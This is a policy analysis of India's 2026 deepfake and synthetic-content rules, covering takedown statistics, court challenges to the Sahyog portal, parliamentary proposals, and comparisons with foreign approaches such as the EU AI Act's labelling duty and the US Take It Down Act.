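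The rules require large platforms to ask about and check every upload, but only to find out whether it is synthetic, and most synthetic content can stay up with a label. The bigger danger comes from the banned category, where software may have to decide whether a fake video of a minister is deceptive or funny. Detectors make many mistakes on the easier question of whether a video is fake, and they are not built to tell deception from humor.

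In a joint report on AI governance in India, IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a non-profit research group, said they expect journalism that uses AI for clarity or translation to be blocked automatically, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026). They also objected to the lack of an explicit exemption for journalism, art and satire.

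MeitY partly addressed this objection when it narrowed its draft, and WITNESS acknowledges that the final text includes some of its recommendations. The changes protect a newspaper that subtitles an interview but do much less for a satirist who clones a minister's voice. A short exemption for clearly labelled satire would help the satirist.

The joint report also describes a whistleblower who redacts a document with AI and leaves a permanent digital trace in it. This example is not very convincing, since the rules exclude routine editing. A source who speaks on camera with an AI-generated face and voice is in more danger, because that video probably counts as SGI and its metadata could lead the police to the company that holds the source's account records.

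### How much officials have removed since February

The Indian Express reported nearly 195,000 blocking orders in five months, a figure that has become the best-known measure of the new regime. Several outlets compared it with an earlier average of six orders a day, which suggests a 200-fold increase, but the available counts measure different things.

| Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
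| To March 2025 | about 111,000 | Items blocked under section 79(3)(b), according to the Home Ministry |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 | Orders sent through Sahyog to 19 platforms |
| July to December 2025 | over 41,000 | Items Meta restricted in India |
| March to July 2026 | about 195,000 | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, mostly through Sahyog |
| March to July 2026 | 298,000 | Web addresses flagged for removal, according to the government |

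The six-a-day figure covers only Sahyog in its first year, when officials were also sending notices by other means. Meta's numbers make a better baseline. The company restricted about 7,000 items a month in the second half of 2025 and received about 36,000 orders a month from March to July 2026. That still suggests roughly a fivefold increase. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts items and the second counts orders, which can each cover more than one item.

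Dureja notes that a single order can cover hundreds of posts. But if the government's count of web addresses is right, the average order covered only about one and a half addresses.

State governments flagged 82% of the addresses, according to official figures, although Dureja's headline attributes the orders to "the Union", meaning the central government. Abuse could therefore come from governments of any party, and a reform aimed only at ministries in Delhi would miss most of the notices.

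In its defence, the government said that Indians post 78,703 items on Meta's services every 68 seconds, the average time between orders, and that one of them may well be unlawful. That is 100 million items a day, the top of the range of 10 to 100 million daily social media posts given in Civilsdaily's *March to July, Govt sent one blocking order to social media firms* (2026), a study guide for civil service candidates. Officials therefore flag a tiny share of what Indians post, but this doesn't show that they flag the right posts, because a government could silence its main critics and still remove very little.

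No published figure separates deepfakes from other removed content. Dureja lists deepfakes among the Instagram removals that users described, alongside posts about student protests, ethanol in fuel and the West Bengal election, but gives no example of a removed deepfake. Harmful fakes also leave less of a record when officials remove them, because fraudsters are unlikely to complain to the press. The known disputes are therefore a biased sample. They show that officials and platforms have removed journalism and political criticism, but not how often.

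There are many such cases:

- In February, platforms withheld two animated cartoons of Modi and a post by Sabeer Bhatia, a co-founder of Hotmail, about a Sanskrit verse Modi had quoted, according to Siasat's *Govt orders mass takedown of social media posts criticising, mocking PM Modi* (2026).
- On 29 March the Facebook page of Molitics, a digital news platform, became unavailable throughout India. Molitics went to the Delhi High Court, as Unnikrishnan (2026), in *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?*, describes.
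- In July, Meta removed a report on Kashmiris injured by police pellets but left the Hindi translation on Instagram, according to The Wire's *Between March and July, Govt Issued a Blocking Order Every 68 Seconds*. If the report was unlawful in English, it is hard to see why it was lawful in Hindi.

The student protests over leaked exam papers, from 6 June to 25 July, produced the most complaints. A senior official told Indian Express that a "considerable share" of the orders came as the protests grew, according to The Wire. The Press Information Bureau denied that blocking had surged because of them. It has not published monthly figures, which would show who is right. SFLC.in (2026) sent Meta a list of protest-related removals since 20 July that it had verified, and said users had received little or no explanation.

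Some of these removals may have been Meta's own mistakes. According to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party*, the company also restricted access for a few hours to a video of Modi addressing students, then apologised and blamed a technical glitch. Users who don't receive the notice cannot tell whether a post was restricted because of a government order or a software fault.

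### The court cases

X Corp, which owns X, asked the Karnataka High Court in March 2025 to stop officials from using section 79(3)(b) to order takedowns. It argued that the section only protects platforms and that section 69A is the proper route. The central government replied that Sahyog is a tool for efficient enforcement and does not bypass any law, according to MediaNews4U (2025).

A single judge dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025, holding that social media could not be left in "a state of anarchic freedom" (Bar and Bench, *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*). He called Sahyog an "instrument of public good" and held that X, as an American company, could not rely on Article 19, which protects citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* points out that Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law, does apply to foreign companies, and criticises the court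 for engaging too little with X's arguments. X appealed to a larger bench of the same court on 14 November (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*).

As Indian citizens, Kamra and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior advocate, do not have X's difficulty with Article 19. They went to the Bombay High Court on 4 February 2026, six days before MeitY notified its AI rules. Mahajani (2026), in *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*, reports that they want the court to dismantle Sahyog and confine blocking to section 69A. They say "thousands of individual officers" can now order removals. Kamra's lawyer cited a request to remove a satirical post about a chief minister's trip to Davos.

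Their petitions challenged the 2025 amendment to the rule on official notices, not the February 2026 rules. The court later gave Kamra a week to update his petition to address a new rule change, according to Particle's *Bombay HC Sets Deadlines in Kamra Challenge to SAHYOG Portal, IT Rules*. That change was most likely the February amendment, which cut the deadline in the rule he was challenging. If so, his case may test the three-hour limit, but it does not obviously cover the duties to label and check synthetic content.

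Neither High Court can now proceed, because on 22 July the Supreme Court stayed four cases: those of X, Kamra and Jagtiani, and an appeal by DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers. The order, *Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026), followed the central government's request to move all four cases to the Supreme Court. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

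The stay halted the challenges but not the notices, so the delay favours the government. The government had already been slow in Bombay, where it had not filed a reply by mid-July, according to Benwal (2026) in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*.

The government also wants the Supreme Court to hear these cases together with its appeal over the fact-check unit, arguing that the Karnataka and Bombay courts read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* objects that the two courts considered different rules, one about what users may not post and the other about how platforms must remove it. The rules do differ, but both cases concern how much power the government can give itself over speech by attaching conditions to safe harbour. On 10 March the Supreme Court agreed to hear the fact-check appeal but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, so the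 unit still has no legal power over platforms.

In an order of 15 October in a case about child sexual abuse material, Supreme Court judges wrote that their expectations of the Sahyog portal were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing", according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The order, Supreme Court of India's *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), also has a section on the need for proper notice and a way to lodge grievances. The judges did not decide whether officials may use the portal against political speech. But judges who want Sahyog to do more are unlikely to dismantle it, and they seem more likely to keep it and give users better safeguards.

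## Will India pass a stronger law, and what might it contain?

The courts can narrow the February rules, but only Vaishnaw's ministry or Parliament can make the stronger regulation he called for at the summit. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on deepfakes or on AI in general, although it had changed its position on whether India needs one.

In November 2025 the government released its India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out principles for companies and officials but created no new legal duties. That week S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary and MeitY's most senior civil servant, told Aryan of Business Standard that if innovation came first, "regulation is not the priority today", but that the government would act if a law became necessary. According to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the government's stated preference in December was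 still to rely on existing laws as far as possible. Vaishnaw's appeal in February therefore went further than his ministry's position two months earlier.

### What the parliamentary committee asked for

Vaishnaw said in February that a parliamentary committee had already studied the matter. He most likely meant the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a cross-party committee chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the BJP. The committee submitted a report on fake news in September 2025, and Vaishnaw later thanked its members in Parliament, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Fake News Endangers Democracy,' Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Pushes For Strict Action*.

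No Indian statute defines fake news, and the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology wanted the government to write a definition into the rules for print, television and digital media. The committee listed several definitions proposed by witnesses but didn't choose between them. The broadest covers any news or data that is "wholly or partly false", which would include a misprinted cricket score. The most careful requires an intent to deceive and a factual claim, which excludes opinion and recognisable satire. The content must also be capable of significantly misleading a reasonable person and have the potential to cause harm.

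A forged concession speech meets all four conditions, while a comedian's obvious sketch does not. The listed harms include "undermining the integrity of democratic processes", but that is not one of the constitution's eight grounds for restricting speech. The government would have to tie the definition to one of those grounds, or the Bombay High Court's objections to the fact-check unit would apply to it too.

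The broadcasting ministry told the committee that the media rules "fail to offer a credible deterrence" because none of them punishes fake news specifically. The Editors Guild of India replied that the criminal code already punishes it in some cases, with up to three years in prison, and argued that penalties should be limited to civil measures such as fines. According to Sriram's *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (2025), the committee recommended stricter fines for platforms that offend repeatedly. It also wanted the government to consider cancelling the accreditation of journalists or creators guilty of spreading false stories. That would worry reporters who need accreditation to enter government buildings, but it would not affect anonymous forgers, who have none.

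The committee's most controversial idea was to have ministries explore "the feasibility of licensing requirements for AI content creators" (quoted in National Herald's *Can bigger fines stop spread of fake news?*). The Week (2025) said the proposal covered people who make AI-based videos. Licensing would be a poor way to stop deepfakes, because forgers would not apply. Anyone with a phone can make a deepfake, so the government would have to license a large part of the population or leave most makers out. Satirists who applied would need officials' permission to keep working, and those officials might belong to the government they mock.

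A better proposal was for an independent body to decide fake news cases across all media and recommend penalties, because officials now judge criticism of their own government. But the committee wanted MeitY represented on the body, which would make it less independent when judging criticism of the government.

The committee also recommended learning from France, where a 2018 law leaves the decision to a judge. In the three months before a national election, a candidate or party can ask the court to stop the mass spread of false claims online, and the judge has 48 hours to rule. The standard is high, and in an early case in 2019 a Paris court refused to act against a misleading tweet by the interior minister. The French procedure would give India the outside review that the three-hour limit leaves out, but an actual deepfake could circulate for up to two days longer.

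### Two reports that lagged behind the rules

On 30 March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented a second report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*. It covers subjects from tax collection to weapons, with only a few pages on deepfakes. The committee asked the government to consider a single broad law against the misuse of AI. It also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act. The government first presented the Act's principles in March 2023, and the Home Ministry described the Act as still "under formulation".

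The committee also urged MeitY to speed up work on its draft rules on synthetic content, although those rules had already been in force for five weeks. Toppo (2026), in *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*, summarised the request without noting this.

In August, the committee published its assessment of the government's response to the fake news report. The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026) reported that the committee welcomed MeitY's "draft amendments" and again wanted the government to examine licensing. The measures the committee described closely resemble the ones already in force. MeitY probably wrote its reply before February, and nobody updated it. Mistakenly describing the measures as drafts may also have added to the impression in that week's newspapers that the rules were only a proposal.

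So the committee had twice endorsed stronger action without examining how the existing rules worked. It may examine them next. In late October it chose 17 subjects to review in 2026–27, including AI safety and deepfakes, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). To make the review useful, the committee would need to ask MeitY for figures missing from the public record, such as how many of the notices sent to platforms concern deepfakes.

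### Bills from individual members

In December 2025 Shrikant Shinde, whose Shiv Sena party is allied with the BJP, introduced a deepfake bill in the Lok Sabha as a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. It would require the prior consent of anyone a deepfake depicts, punish people who make or spread deepfakes maliciously, and set up a task force. A consent requirement is easy to understand and would cover both forged speeches and fake nudes. Without a broad exception, it would also outlaw realistic satire, because few ministers would consent to being mocked.

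In the session that began in July 2026, members listed three more bills, all about children's safety online. Nadkarni writes that none is likely to be taken up, which is normal for private members' bills. Parliament has passed only 14 since independence, the last in 1970. Such bills are useful mainly as evidence of opinion, and Shinde's bill shows that at least one of the BJP's allies would support a specific law on deepfakes.

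### The consultation paper and its delay

On 3 July 2026 Krishnan said of AI that "we may need to make a new law" and that "the time is getting right", according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). He said existing law had been adequate for the initial concerns about AI, such as deepfakes, which is Kumar's example. His reason for a new law was later threats. This is hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's view in February that deepfakes themselves needed much stronger regulation. On 9 July, Nadkarni reports, Krishnan said the ministry would begin consulting interested groups and drafting.

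On 8 October, Vaishnaw said the government would publish a consultation paper focused on AI safety within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He complained that people believe deepfakes and "get lured into doing wrong things". He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution" combining law and technical tools, with industry taking the main responsibility. The paper would be the foundation of that framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). On 23 October, he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

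The month ended without a consultation paper. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. The ministry's excuse is believable, because a paper drafted in October could easily look out of date by December. It also suggests that deepfakes no longer determine the timetable, since the ministry could consult on labels and impersonation without waiting for news about encryption.

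India will probably pass an AI law eventually, but not soon. India's last big technology law, on data protection, took five years to get from the first official draft in 2018 to the 2023 Act, and the detailed rules followed only in November 2025. An AI law still needs a consultation paper, a draft bill and a vote, and probably detailed rules too. It is very unlikely to be in force when the first 2027 state elections begin in February.

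Vaishnaw's search for consensus is a political choice, since Modi's alliance has a majority in the Lok Sabha and could pass a bill without the opposition. His broadcasting ministry had already told the committee that a new law on fake news needed "broader consultation and consensus building". In the meantime, MeitY can tighten the IT Rules without a vote, as it did in February.

### Labels: the European Union and China

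Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For satire and art, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

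India already requires labels and metadata, so the main thing it could borrow from Europe is the rule on who must provide them. Europe places the duty on whoever provides the AI system, even if the system is free and open-source, whereas India's IT Rules apply only to intermediaries. When a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, the junior IT minister said it depends on the service and what the AI does, Nadkarni reports. A law could settle this by placing the duty on AI developers. It could also replace the loss of safe harbour, a penalty no platform has ever suffered for late compliance, with fines scaled to company size.

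The cost of building and maintaining marking systems would fall hardest on small Indian developers, and a determined forger could still remove the mark. It is too early to know whether Article 50 works, because the older systems came under it only this month. It also does not require private individuals who make deepfakes for fun to disclose them.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and are closer to India's, because they also bind platforms and users. AI services must add a visible label and hidden metadata. Platforms then sort uploads by how strong the evidence is:

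- If the metadata shows that AI made the file, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no metadata but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the label says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of AI, the label says that it is suspected.

This is more accurate than India's single label, since a classifier's guess is much weaker evidence than a signed record. It would also give Indian platforms an option between ignoring an uncertain result and treating it as proof. But if fakes are rare, most of the videos marked "suspected" would be genuine, and a politician filmed taking a bribe could use the label to cast doubt on the recording.

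Large Chinese platforms introduced the labels, and the authorities have punished accounts for leaving them off. Neither fact shows how many fakes go unlabelled or whether viewers are harder to fool. China also enforces the measures through a censorship system that India's constitution would not allow.

### A ban before voting: South Korea

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers even labelled deepfakes, though labelling makes them legal before that period. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000).

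This approach is attractive because officials only have to decide whether a video is a realistic fake made for a campaign, not whether it is deceptive. It would cover some of the hardest Indian cases, including material that parties publish themselves, and give the Election Commission a statutory penalty, which its advisories lack.

The threat of prison did not stop people from posting election deepfakes in South Korea. The country's election commission sought the removal of 388 before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and of more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. Some of that increase may be due to more thorough searching, and nobody knows how many deepfakes there would have been without the ban.

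The ban would be more restrictive in India, because some state is nearly always about to vote and a video posted in one state is visible in all the others. It would also forbid much of what Indian parties openly use AI for, such as translating a candidate's speech or recreating a dead leader with the party's approval.

A much shorter ban would keep most of the benefit. Indian election law already forbids showing election material on television and similar media in the 48 hours before polls close. Parliament could extend that rule to realistic fakes of candidates, wherever people post them, which would cover the hours when a forger has most to gain.

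American states have tried similar bans, and federal judges have blocked several of them. California's 2024 law banned materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. The law allowed parody if it carried a label as large as the biggest text in the video, but on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 for violating freedom of speech. Earlier that month he had struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from that kind of liability. In January 2026 another federal judge ruled against Hawaii's law.

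These rulings do not bind Indian judges, and the American constitution protects false speech more strongly than India's does. They are most relevant to how an Indian law should be drafted. The California law failed partly because it was broad and its parody exception was unusable, and an Indian court could object to both faults because restrictions on speech must be reasonable.

### A right to one's own face: Denmark

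In 2025 the Danish government proposed to amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice. Victims would not have to show that the fake defamed them or cost them money. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government originally planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026, and there are no results to judge it by yet.

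Indian judges have been building a similar right case by case. According to Nadkarni, on 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely tied the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. The judges asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material, which left victims having to go to court.

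Most Indians cannot afford to seek the protection that film stars and ministers can get from the High Court. A statute would extend it to them, perhaps through a cheap tribunal. The statute could also settle who may consent on behalf of the dead, which the Election Commission's rules leave open. Karunanidhi's family and party wanted his likeness in the campaign, but Modi presumably did not want his mother's in an opponent's video.

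Politicians might use the right more than anyone else. A minister who dislikes a sketch could sue over the use of his face instead of having to prove defamation, so the exception for satire would have to be much clearer than anything in the present rules. The right would also not cover fakes of events or whole communities, so no individual could have used it against the Assam BJP's video of Muslim crowds.

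### Removing intimate images: the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether they are real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

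India's two-hour limit is already far stricter. A statute could add an offence that clearly covers fabricated intimate images. The IT Act's privacy section punishes publishing an image of a person's "private area", but a defendant could argue that a fabricated body is not the victim's. Prosecutors can use the obscenity sections, but those treat the picture as an affront to public morals, whether or not the woman consented. Requiring platforms to look for copies would also help, since a victim now has to find and report each one.

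American civil liberties groups object that the Act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. Before signing it, Donald Trump told Congress that he would use it too because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. However, the Act covers only intimate images, and removing a lawful one by mistake is a smaller loss than removing a news report. In 2026, an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Act. No independent figures yet show whether platforms meet the 48-hour limit.

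The House of Representatives passed the Act by 409 votes to 2. If Vaishnaw wants consensus in Parliament, he is most likely to get it on this subject.

The table applies the four foreign approaches to the kinds of content that have caused trouble in India.

| | Forged concession speech | Old clip with a false caption | Fabricated nude image | Labelled satire of a minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU labelling duty | Needs a label | Not covered | Needs a label | Lawful, with a discreet label |
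| South Korean ban, in the last 90 days | Illegal | Not covered | Illegal if used to campaign | Illegal if used to campaign |
| Danish proposal | The candidate can demand removal | Not covered | The victim can demand removal | Lawful |
| Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered | A crime, with removal in 48 hours | Not covered |

None of them covers old clips with false captions. Fact-checkers find such clips far more often than deepfakes in Indian elections, so a new law modelled on any of them would not cover most election fakes.

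### What came of the talks with other countries

At the summit, Vaishnaw was reportedly discussing technical and legal solutions with ministers from more than 30 countries. The talks do not seem to have produced an agreement, shared standard or joint statement on deepfakes. The parliamentary committee's AI report lists eight documents from the summit, on subjects such as science, job training and access to computing power, but none specifically about deepfakes. The closest is a plan, mentioned in the summit's declaration, for a shared collection of safety tools.

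The talks may have continued in private, and the consultation paper could still draw on them. Their most practical result would be a common format for provenance metadata, which the Indian rules do not specify. Most of the tools and platforms that Indians use belong to foreign companies. If governments agreed on one format, a platform in India could read the metadata in a video made with a tool from almost anywhere.
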